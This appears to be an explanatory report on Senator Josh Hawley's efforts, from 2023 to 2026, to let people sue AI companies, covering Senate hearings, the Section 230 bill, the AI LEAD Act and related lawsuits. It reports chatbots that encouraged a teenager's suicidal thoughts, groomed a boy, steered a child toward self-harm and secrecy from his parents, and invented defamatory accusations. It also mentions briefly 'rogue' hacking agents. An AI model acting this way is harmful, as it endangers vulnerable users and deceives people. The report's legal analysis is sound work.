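# Senator Josh Hawley's proposal to let individuals sue AI companies

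## The 2023 Senate hearings and the case for lawsuits

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has argued since May 2023 that people harmed by artificial intelligence should be able to sue the companies that make it. Several bills have included versions of this idea, but none is known to have become law. The newest, which Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy introduced on 1 October 2026, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley had called for new AI regulation at a Senate hearing the day before, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency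 After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that by then Hawley thought AI developers should face the standards of product liability.

Hawley first made the proposal on 16 May 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

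### The legal terms

Most American lawsuits over injuries rest on tort law, a body of rules made mainly by state courts that requires people who wrong others to pay for the damage. Congress can add to it by statute, but a statute does not automatically let anyone sue. For example, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, but a cheated customer can only complain to the Commission and cannot sue under the Act. A **private right of action** is a provision that lets individuals, not only the government, sue over a violation or harm.

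**Negligence** is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing has to show that the company owed a duty of care, did less than a reasonably careful company would have done, and so caused a real injury. In a case about AI, much of the dispute would be over how much testing a careful company does before it releases a model.

Under **strict liability**, the plaintiff must still prove the injury and its cause, but the defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives.

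**Products liability** makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for injuries caused by defective products. The defect may be in a single badly made unit, in the design of the whole line, or in a missing warning. Liability for a badly made unit is strict. A design claim is often close to a negligence claim, because many courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. At the May hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina gave the example of a ladder, saying that if it doesn't work, you can sue the people who made it. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 builds on this body of law.

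Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from most liability for content provided by others. Graham compared such a service to a billboard company, because the victim of a slander can sue the slanderer but not the billboard's owner. The comparison fits chatbots poorly, since the company's own system composes the words. Marcus made this distinction between reproducing content and generating it, but added that nobody really knew whether Section 230 applied. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming its protection. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that June, would have settled the question by law.

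### "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

By Hawley's second turn, near the end of the almost three-hour hearing, a new federal agency had become the most popular remedy. Graham wanted one that could grant and revoke AI companies' licences. Altman said he would be enthusiastic about it, and Marcus, who had already asked for a Cabinet-level organisation, agreed. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont had concluded that Congress alone could never keep up with the technology. Montgomery was the exception, and preferred to build on existing regulators.

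Hawley acknowledged that an agency might work, but said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He called this the history of the past hundred years but gave no examples. As an alternative, he asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He said Congress could pass a statute creating a federal right of action, which would let private individuals take their evidence to court. It would be broad enough to allow class actions, in which one case decides the claims of many people. He mentioned people who had received medical or election misinformation as possible plaintiffs.

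Altman seemed puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" Graham had asked him much the same question earlier, and Altman had said it was beyond his legal expertise. Hawley replied that no federal right of action guaranteed that people harmed by generative AI could get into court. Altman still thought other laws would cover such a case, but said that clearer laws on the technology and on consumer protection would "definitely" be good.

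Marcus was more critical. He said existing laws predate AI and leave gaps, and cited copyright and mass-produced misinformation, where someone might put out billions of false items, no single one of which is the problem. He also said Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is itself a powerful tool, and asked how IBM would like to face one for $100 billion. Marcus then clarified that he did not want to rule out litigation, but objected to relying on it.

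Altman was largely right that people could already sue AI companies under state tort law. Three weeks after the hearing, The Washington Times (2023) reported that the radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court over ChatGPT text that reportedly included false claims that he had committed fraud. Montgomery made a similar point about discrimination, saying that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether a tool or a person made the decision.

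A federal right could still reach harms for which tort law has no ready category. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota told the same hearing that her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and that it had sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. A voter who went there would have lost a vote, but tort law mostly compensates injuries to body, property, finances or reputation. A federal right would also let people bring claims for small sums in federal court. Plaintiffs with state claims can generally sue there only if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A federal right would also put the whole country under one rule, which matters for class actions because judges often refuse to combine claims that fall under different state laws.

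In May, Hawley left out details that would determine how much of this a plaintiff would gain. He spoke of people who "were harmed" and did not say whether they would have to prove carelessness. Montgomery's company wanted liability to depend on reasonable care, which is a negligence standard, and she agreed when Blumenthal suggested that such a duty fitted a private right of action. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would be a far larger change. Hawley also did not say whether the federal right would add to state claims or replace them, which lawyers call preemption. A weak federal right that preempted stronger state ones would leave some plaintiffs worse off.

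### From five principles to a joint framework

On 7 June 2023 Hawley published five principles for AI legislation. As Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023) lists them, Congress should:

1. create private rights of action against companies for harm from AI models;
2. forbid AI models to harvest sensitive personal data without consent;
3. keep companies from deploying or promoting generative AI to children;
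4. block trade in AI technology with China;
5. require a licence for work on generative AI models.

The order of the principles fits what Hawley had said in May. The last item, licensing, is harder to reconcile with those remarks, because the licences would have to come from a government body of the kind he had just called prone to capture. The principles do not name one. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he defended the first item, the right to sue, by saying that AI would probably put power in the hands of corporations and governments, so individuals needed "real power" of their own. That argument supports lawsuits even if a good regulator exists.

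Hawley returned to the theme at the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July. According to the transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called access to court a "critical foundational right" and said that rights on paper mean nothing to people who cannot enforce them in court. Blumenthal said in his opening statement that day that he had come to support a regulatory agency that would also fund research into countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. Hawley's opening statement did not mention an agency.

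Their joint framework followed on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The text from Senator Blumenthal's office, an outline for a bill, combines the two remedies. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Applicants would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting, and the body could audit them. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules "to mitigate capture and revolving door ...", apparently in response to Hawley's complaint in May.

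The framework would let the oversight body enforce the law and private individuals sue when an AI system breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other "cognizable harms", meaning harms that a court will recognise. That wording is narrower than Hawley's talk of throwing open the courthouse doors, because it leaves which harms count to be decided later. The framework also called on Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in Conventus Law that the private right of action could bring a spate of lawsuits.

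On 16 May 2023 Hawley presented lawsuits as an alternative to an agency, saying he had "a little different idea". From June he accepted licensing alongside lawsuits, and in September he put his name to a framework that included an oversight body. After the spring of 2023, his position is therefore better described as support for lawsuits in addition to an agency. His emphasis changed less than his formal position, however. The framework was a joint text with Blumenthal, who had stated his support for an agency before Hawley did. In January 2024, in remarks that appear in his office's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed*, Hawley again asked that parents and others harmed by AI "have their day in court", as they could against any other company. In a release from Hawley's office about a later bill by the two senators on personal data, Blumenthal said that consumers need legal tools of their own,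 "not relying on government enforcement alone".

### Courts against agencies

Hawley's best argument is that the industry could capture a new agency, and people who wanted an agency conceded much of it. Marcus told Welch that an agency might only appear to act while its rules kept small competitors out. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. People can sue without a regulator's permission, and an industry cannot easily win over every judge and jury in the country. But Congress would have to create the right to sue, and the industry can lobby Congress. Axios noted that proposals for a private right of action against social media companies had failed under that kind of pressure, and Hawley said he expected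 the AI companies to "circle the wagons" too.

Lawsuits also bring out documents, because before a trial each side can demand the other's internal records and question its staff under oath, a stage called discovery. This would matter with AI, where outsiders often cannot tell what a company knew. Marcus complained in May that only people like Altman knew what GPT-4 had been trained on. But discovery normally starts only after someone has been hurt and has a claim that survives the first challenges, and courts often let companies keep the documents they hand over confidential. An auditor of the kind in the September framework could examine a company earlier.

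Juries can also base damages on what an injury cost the plaintiff, whereas a statute usually caps a regulator's fine. Hawley's $100 billion question to IBM relied on the prospect of such damages. But awards vary a great deal and most cases settle before a verdict, so a company gets only a rough idea of what a harm will cost it.

But a lawsuit comes after the harm. Graham pointed out that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, compared a powerful model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the authorities certify before an airline can fly it. Smith testified on 12 September 2023, and the transcript of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), shows that Hawley was also concerned about acting only after harm. When he pressed Smith to keep children off Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Smith said that the company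 could now fix faults within hours or days. Hawley objected that this meant fixing things after the fact, with 13-year-olds as guinea pigs.

The best reply to this objection is deterrence. Blumenthal said in May that forcing companies to think ahead about the results of their decisions "can be the most powerful tool of all". A company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. That reason is weaker if victims can't trace the injury to the company or the company couldn't pay for it, and some of the harms in the later debate over AI agents may be too large for a company to pay for. For a child's death, damages are a poor remedy even when the company can pay in full. In such cases the objection seems to deserve more weight than Hawley gave it in May, and his licensing principle suggests that he came to think so.

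Klobuchar shared Marcus's concern about the delay and cost of lawsuits. She said that asking local newspapers to sue all the time over AI companies' use of their work could not be the answer, because they would never keep up. Hawley's class actions partly address this concern, since they let many small claimants share one set of lawyers. So does his point that the threat of a suit may change a company's conduct long before a judgment. His jibe about the speed of Congress is less convincing, because a federal right of action needs an act of Congress just as an agency does, and in October 2026 he was still introducing bills.

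The last objection is that courts lack the expertise to judge AI systems. Marcus wanted an agency because the risks were many, the field moved fast and someone had to follow it full time. A judge or jury sees one accident, hears paid experts from both sides and must decide what testing would have been adequate, and another court may decide differently. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University who testified beside Smith, gave the strongest answer to this objection. He said that courts already have a theory of defective design and that lawmakers should use it. He also doubted that audits and certifications, the usual regulatory substitute, could replace "meaningful liability when AI systems harm the public", because industry turns them into box-checking.

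Regulators would also face technical questions. At the same hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Smith what level of capability should bring a model under regulation. Smith said that people across industry, government and universities were still trying to work that out. A licensing law has to set that level before anyone is hurt and will not cover models below it, while a court can start from an injury that has already happened.

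## The attempt to remove Section 230 protection from AI, 2023 to 2024

Section 230 often ends a suit against an online service before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents. On 14 June 2023, four weeks after the first hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which would have removed that defence in cases about generative AI.

### What the bill would have changed

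The U.S. Senate bill *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* is very short and would add an exception and a definition to the 1996 law. Under the exception, Section 230 would no longer "impair or limit" any civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, against the provider of an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service". The bill would define generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

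The bill would have changed criminal liability only by allowing state charges, because Section 230 has never blocked federal prosecutions. It would also have kept one part of the old protection, clause (c)(2)(A), which shields a service that removes objectionable material in good faith.

To lose protection under the bill, a service also had to have supplied or used the AI itself. If someone made a fake video with one company's tool and uploaded it to another company's site, the toolmaker would have lost its protection, but the site would normally have kept it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), the sponsors' announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, used deepfakes (lifelike false images of real people) as its example. But much of the harm from a deepfake comes from its circulation, and the bill would not have reached a site that only circulated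 it.

The bill removes a defence but defines no new wrong and provides no damages, so a plaintiff would still have needed a claim under some other law, usually state tort law. The announcement nevertheless said the bill would "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models to sue AI companies", and Axios' *Bipartisan bill denies Section 230 protection for AI* reported it in similar terms. That is true only for people who already had a claim that Section 230 would have blocked. A voter whom ChatGPT sent to the invented polling place in Klobuchar's example would probably still have had no claim. S. 1993 therefore did not create the federal right of action that Hawley had asked for in May, and Blumenthal's description of it as a "first step" was fairer than the announcement's.

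### Is a chatbot's output someone else's content?

The bill's effect would have depended on whether Section 230 already protects chatbots. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that comes from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company therefore loses the protection if it helped create the words at issue.

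The argument for protecting chatbots is that they repackage what other people wrote, in response to requests from users rather than the company. Jess Miers, in an article that the R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023) cites, likened ChatGPT to a search engine or autocomplete. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts had stretched Section 230 as far as they could to protect online services, and that Hawley had proposed his bill because he expected them to continue.

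Marcus's distinction between reproducing content and generating it weighs against this view. According to the same letter, the lawmakers who wrote Section 230 also hold that these tools create new content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, though not in a ruling. He said that AI generates content that goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", as GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* responds to the point about repackaging by arguing that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, and that this does not excuse a person who assembles them into a libel.

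This seems the better reading when the model invented the accusation, since no one else provided it. It is weaker when a chatbot copies or shortens an existing passage.

The sponsors had some reason to want the question settled. Despite Altman's assurance to Graham, OpenAI has since argued in court that Section 230 bars a family's claims over a teenager's suicide, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

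No appeals court seems to have decided by late 2026 whether Section 230 protects the output of generative AI. In January 2026 Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, described a "legal day of reckoning" as yet to come. The most useful ruling so far is in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors said they had lost money to fraudulent Facebook advertisements for a Chinese penny stock, and that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court for northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea, but the language "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. The law professor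 Eric Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests *Bouck* may mean that Section 230 protects text a model copies verbatim but not new text it generates.

*Bouck* is weak support for a general rule. The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that his decision does not bind other courts. However, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 protection early in a case when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed materially to unlawful content.

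In June 2026 Seeborg nevertheless dismissed the investors' suit because a 1998 securities statute bars state-law claims of that kind. S. 1993 would not have prevented the dismissal. The investors had tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made false statements, and that argument turned the case into a securities claim.

### A defamation case with and without the bill

Suppose a chatbot tells a hospital manager that a nurse who has applied for a job was once convicted of stealing drugs. The story is false and appears nowhere else. The nurse doesn't get the job and sues the chatbot's maker for defamation in a state court.

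Without the bill, the company can ask the judge to dismiss the case under Section 230 by arguing that the statement came from its training text and the manager's prompt. The company would probably lose if the judge followed *Bouck*, but the nurse would still have to pay a lawyer to fight the motion, and another judge might disagree with Seeborg. The bill would remove the company's basis for that motion.

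If the chatbot had instead copied the accusation word for word from an old newspaper page, the company would have a good defence without the bill, and the nurse would have to sue the newspaper. Under the bill, she could also sue the company, because it provided generative AI and the exception does not depend on who wrote the words. The bill would therefore have made the biggest difference in cases where the company had the least to do with the content.

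In every version, the nurse still has to prove defamation, which requires a false and damaging statement that reached someone else, some degree of fault by the company, and usually harm.

The radio host Mark Walters lost his Georgia suit against OpenAI on those points. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* lists three grounds for the ruling, none of which is Section 230.

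First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen the disclaimers, knew that ChatGPT makes things up, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it had done so here. Second, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and as a public figure he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

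Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would invent things. The judge answered that this would impose "a standard of strict liability, not negligence". Hawley had left the choice between those two standards open in May 2023, and so did S. 1993.

Goldman thought the suit too weak to show much about how stronger ones would fare, and a later case supports him. The activist Robert Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 AI outputs, including false claims of sexual assault and criminal convictions. Google's motion to dismiss relied on damages, publication and actual malice, not Section 230. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) denied the motion on 24 July. Starbuck alleged that he had written to Google's legal department before the outputs appeared, which could help show that the company knew. Adams also found that Delaware law does not require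 proof that a reader believed the statement. Her ruling settles little about the merits, because at that stage a Delaware plaintiff needs to show only that success is possible. She even let Starbuck rely for now on the AI's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

### The coalition letter

By December 2023 Hawley was preparing to ask the Senate to pass S. 1993 without a committee vote. On 11 December a coalition organised by the think tank TechFreedom wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the bill. The signatories ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. CCIA (2023), a trade association for technology companies, announced the next day that it had joined them.

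Their boldest claim was that the bill would make nearly any website liable for virtually everything its users post. They reasoned that the bill defined generative AI by what a system can do, so predictive text, autocorrect and perhaps spellchecking would count, and almost every site uses something of the kind.

The signatories were mostly right about the definition, although a company could argue that a suggested next word is not "novel" text. But their warning of liability for all posts "simply because it provided predictive text or grammar suggestions" goes too far. The exception depends on whether the conduct behind the claim involves generative AI, so a site that displays a libel typed by hand would not lose its immunity because it also offers a spellchecker. A company can also win a lawsuit without immunity, as OpenAI did against Walters.

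A narrower version of the objection is convincing, which is that the bill would remove a platform's protection even when its AI did not contribute to what makes the content unlawful. The letter describes a musician who writes libellous lyrics and has a platform's AI tool sing them. The platform would lose its protection even though the lie came entirely from the musician. The same could happen when a service uses a generative model to recommend or moderate posts. Clause (c)(2)(A) would still cover removals made in good faith, but the signatories pointed out that a judge can rarely decide good faith without evidence. Seeborg used a more precise test in 2026, asking whether Meta's AI had materially contributed to the fraudulent content. That test distinguished *Bouck* from *Suddeth*, and Congress could have written it into the bill.

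The signatories also worried about state legislation such as a Texas bill of March 2023, which would have made online services liable for letting residents read material that helps them obtain abortion pills. Section 230 would have blocked such a law, but S. 1993 would have removed that protection where the claim involved a service's generative AI. The First Amendment would still have been a defence, but a slower and more expensive one.

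Cost was the other main complaint. Section 230 lets services get weak suits dismissed early, and under S. 1993 a plaintiff could have prevented that by plausibly alleging that AI was involved. Courts have since reduced that advantage. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it Section 230 immunity, according to *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026). A company denied immunity there may now have to litigate for years before it can appeal.

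### Cruz's objection

On 13 December Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, a hostile account, transcribes much of the exchange. Hawley called it "a simple bill" that contained no regulation and only removed a government protection. This was more accurate than his office's description in June. He wanted parents to be able to sue AI companies, as they can sue a company that puts asbestos in baby powder.

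His examples were less apt. One was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Techdirt asked what legal claim the journalist could have brought, and it is hard to think of one, with or without Section 230. Hawley's other example, a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, is much closer to a case a court might hear.

Ted Cruz of Texas, a fellow Republican and the party's senior member on the Commerce Committee, objected. He complained that the committee, which had jurisdiction over the bill, had held no debate, testimony or markup on it. He also feared for the American lead in AI. He said investors had put more than $38 billion into American AI start-ups that year, over 14 times the Chinese figure. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but wanted to withdraw its protection from large platforms that "censor" speech.

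Hawley reminded Cruz that Cruz had once favoured letting people take technology companies to court, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz said he still liked liability as a tool if Congress aimed it at particular conduct, but that "unleashing trial lawyers" on every AI company was not prudent. His objection is close to the best point in the coalition's letter. In the exchange that Techdirt transcribed, Hawley kept to the principle that AI companies should face the same courts as everyone else, and did not respond to the letter's examples of autocomplete and moderation.

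Senator Josh Hawley raised the issue again on 17 January 2024 at a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. According to his office, he asked why the most powerful technology companies in history should be "insulated from accountability" when their products encourage suicide. He assumed that Section 230 insulated them, which no court had decided.

Cruz's objection alone stopped the bill, and the Senate never voted on it. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct (*A bill to waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act*, 2023). Neither sponsor appears to have reintroduced it by early December 2026. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Hawley was still calling for the full repeal of Section 230.

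## The AI LEAD Act and products liability, 2025

In 2023, Hawley's examples of AI harm included a chatbot urging a journalist to leave his wife. Two years later, he could call on parents who had already gone to court. On 16 September 2025, three parents testified at a hearing he chaired of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

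Megan Garcia said her son Sewell Setzer had killed himself at 14 after months of sexual grooming by chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Matthew Raine, whose family had sued OpenAI, said his 16-year-old son Adam had first used ChatGPT for help with homework, and that it later encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said a Character.AI chatbot had introduced her teenage son to self-harm and discouraged him from telling his parents; he was in residential treatment when she testified.

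The parents also described legal obstacles. Doe said that when she sued, the company forced the dispute out of court and into private arbitration, citing terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. Garcia said the company had called her son's last messages trade secrets, so her lawyers had read them but she had not. Blumenthal added that companies defended such suits by arguing that a chatbot is a service, so products liability does not apply.

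At the hearing, Dick Durbin of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and a former trial lawyer, announced a bill that would let victims sue under federal law. "If you put a price on this conduct, it'll change," he told the parents.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia had sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She noted that courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products, and that they disagree about whether online platforms are products. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check ages or its use of human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

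Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that it could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech.

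Like *Bouck*, this was an early ruling that does not bind other courts. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. The case therefore ended without a jury hearing the evidence and without a finding that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

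### What the 2025 bills would change

In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, S. 2367, 2025), which would let people sue anyone who used their personal data or copyrighted work without their express prior consent. Training a generative model would count as a use. A successful plaintiff would get actual damages, three times the profits from the use, or $1,000, whichever was greatest, so successful claims by a million people would be worth at least $1 billion. Plaintiffs could also get punitive damages, an injunction and legal costs. They would not need to prove carelessness or any loss. The bill would also void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers. Despite its title, it is not limited to AI and would apply to almost any business that collects customers' data without such consent.

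Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) on 29 September 2025. It comes closer than S. 1993 to what Hawley had asked for in May 2023, because it would create a federal claim, whereas S. 1993 would only have removed a defence. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley pointed out that parents can sue the maker of a faulty toy car that hurts their child, and asked why AI should be any different.

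The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would settle whether AI systems are products or services by defining every one as a "covered product". An AI system is any software that can make or help with predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, and that uses machine learning or "other algorithmic or computational methods". A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies one. A system's design includes the choice of training data, the testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a company could not defend itself by saying it never intended its model's behavior.

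A claimant could rely on any of four grounds, and would have to show under each that the fault caused the harm.

| Ground | What else the claimant must prove | Proof of carelessness? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the risk | Yes |
| Warnings | The developer did not take reasonable care over warnings or instructions, and knew of the risk or should have foreseen it | Yes |
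| Express warranty | The developer made a specific statement or promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it | No |
| Unreasonably dangerous defect | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse when the developer released it | No |

In 2023, Hawley left open whether plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness. This bill allows claims with or without that proof. Under the fourth ground, a developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The only exception in the text is for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification of the product.

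The fourth ground, which covers unreasonably dangerous defects, could make the first, defective design, nearly redundant. Under the design ground a plaintiff must prove a safer alternative, and one who could not might allege the same flaw as an unreasonably dangerous defect. A judge might not allow this, because the bill applies the requirement to products that are "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", which sounds like the fourth ground too. Jamie Lanphear (2025), a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes on products liability, points out that most states sort strict liability by type of defect. The bill has a single category, and she asks what would count as a defect in software.

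The Act's list of harms is longer than in most products cases. Besides injury, death and property damage, it includes financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Lanphear doubts that anyone knows how to prove such distortion. The voter whom ChatGPT sent to an invented polling place would probably still have no claim, because the list does not include losing a vote.

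A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or for others, would be liable in fewer cases, such as when it deliberately misuses the system or changes its purpose or function in a way the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have expected. A deployer who did neither could have the case against it dismissed if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the court could make the deployer pay in its place. For example, a clinic that licensed a diagnostic tool from a start-up that later failed could have to pay all the damages for the start-up's mistakes. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer.

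The bill would let individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court for damages, an injunction and legal costs. The US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties. The bill does not list companies among those who can sue, although the headings of its liability sections refer to "harm to business or consumer". Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would not start before age 18.

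Under S. 2937, terms of service could not waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. That would invalidate Character.AI's $100 cap on liability. It might not invalidate the company's arbitration clause, because the bill does not mention the Federal Arbitration Act, which S. 2367 overrides by name. In 2012 the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause in a case brought under a consumer-credit law that banned waivers but did not mention arbitration.

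Before offering an AI system in the United States, foreign developers would have to name an agent there to receive legal papers. This would make it easier to start a lawsuit against them, but not to collect any damages awarded.

The bill would also displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. In 2023, Hawley had not said whether a federal right would add to state claims or replace them.

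### A parent's case under the bill

Suppose a companion chatbot praises a 13-year-old girl for eating less and less, until she needs hospital treatment. Her mother sues the developer, which advertises the chatbot as safe for ages 12 and over.

Under the bill, she could sue in federal court as her daughter's legal representative, regardless of where the company is based or how small the claim is. The bill counts illness as a harm. She would not have to argue that a chatbot is a product, or separate its design from its words as Conway did in Garcia's case.

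For the design claim, she must first prove that the company was careless. Its internal records might show that testers saw the safety filter fail in long conversations and that the company released the app anyway. She then needs a safer design that was reasonable at the time, such as one that recognises signs of an eating disorder, stops the role-play and directs the user to help. She must show that this design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the app was not reasonably safe without it. A competitor's app with that feature would be good evidence. The company could answer that the safer design would also have cut off children who needed to talk.

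A plaintiff could avoid proving a safer design only if the court found the existing one "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not expressly define, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes. She must also prove that the defect existed at the time of sale or distribution, which is hard because a chatbot may change every few weeks. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg, in the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), likewise expect difficulty tying a defect to that moment when a system learns.

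A mother who sues over inadequate warnings would have to show that the company knew of the danger or should have foreseen it. The company would struggle to argue that the danger was obvious, because the bill presumes that it is not obvious to a user under 18. She would still have to persuade the jury that a proper warning would have made a difference, perhaps by leading her to keep the app off her daughter's phone.

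The warranty claim may be her easiest. If a court accepts "safe for ages 12 and over" as a material statement about the product, she only needs to show that the statement was untrue and that its being untrue led to the harm. Under the fourth ground, she has to convince the jury that the app was defective and unreasonably dangerous, and the company cannot use its testing as a defence.

Causation is the hardest part on every ground. The mother must prove that the fault was a proximate cause, meaning a sufficiently direct one, though not necessarily the only one. The company will point to her daughter's friends, social media and earlier anxiety, so the mother will want the complete chat logs and a doctor who can match them to the course of the illness. The bill lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that "ordinarily" results from one. That rule works well for an exploding bottle,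 but it would help her little because many girls develop eating disorders without ever using a chatbot.

### The objections

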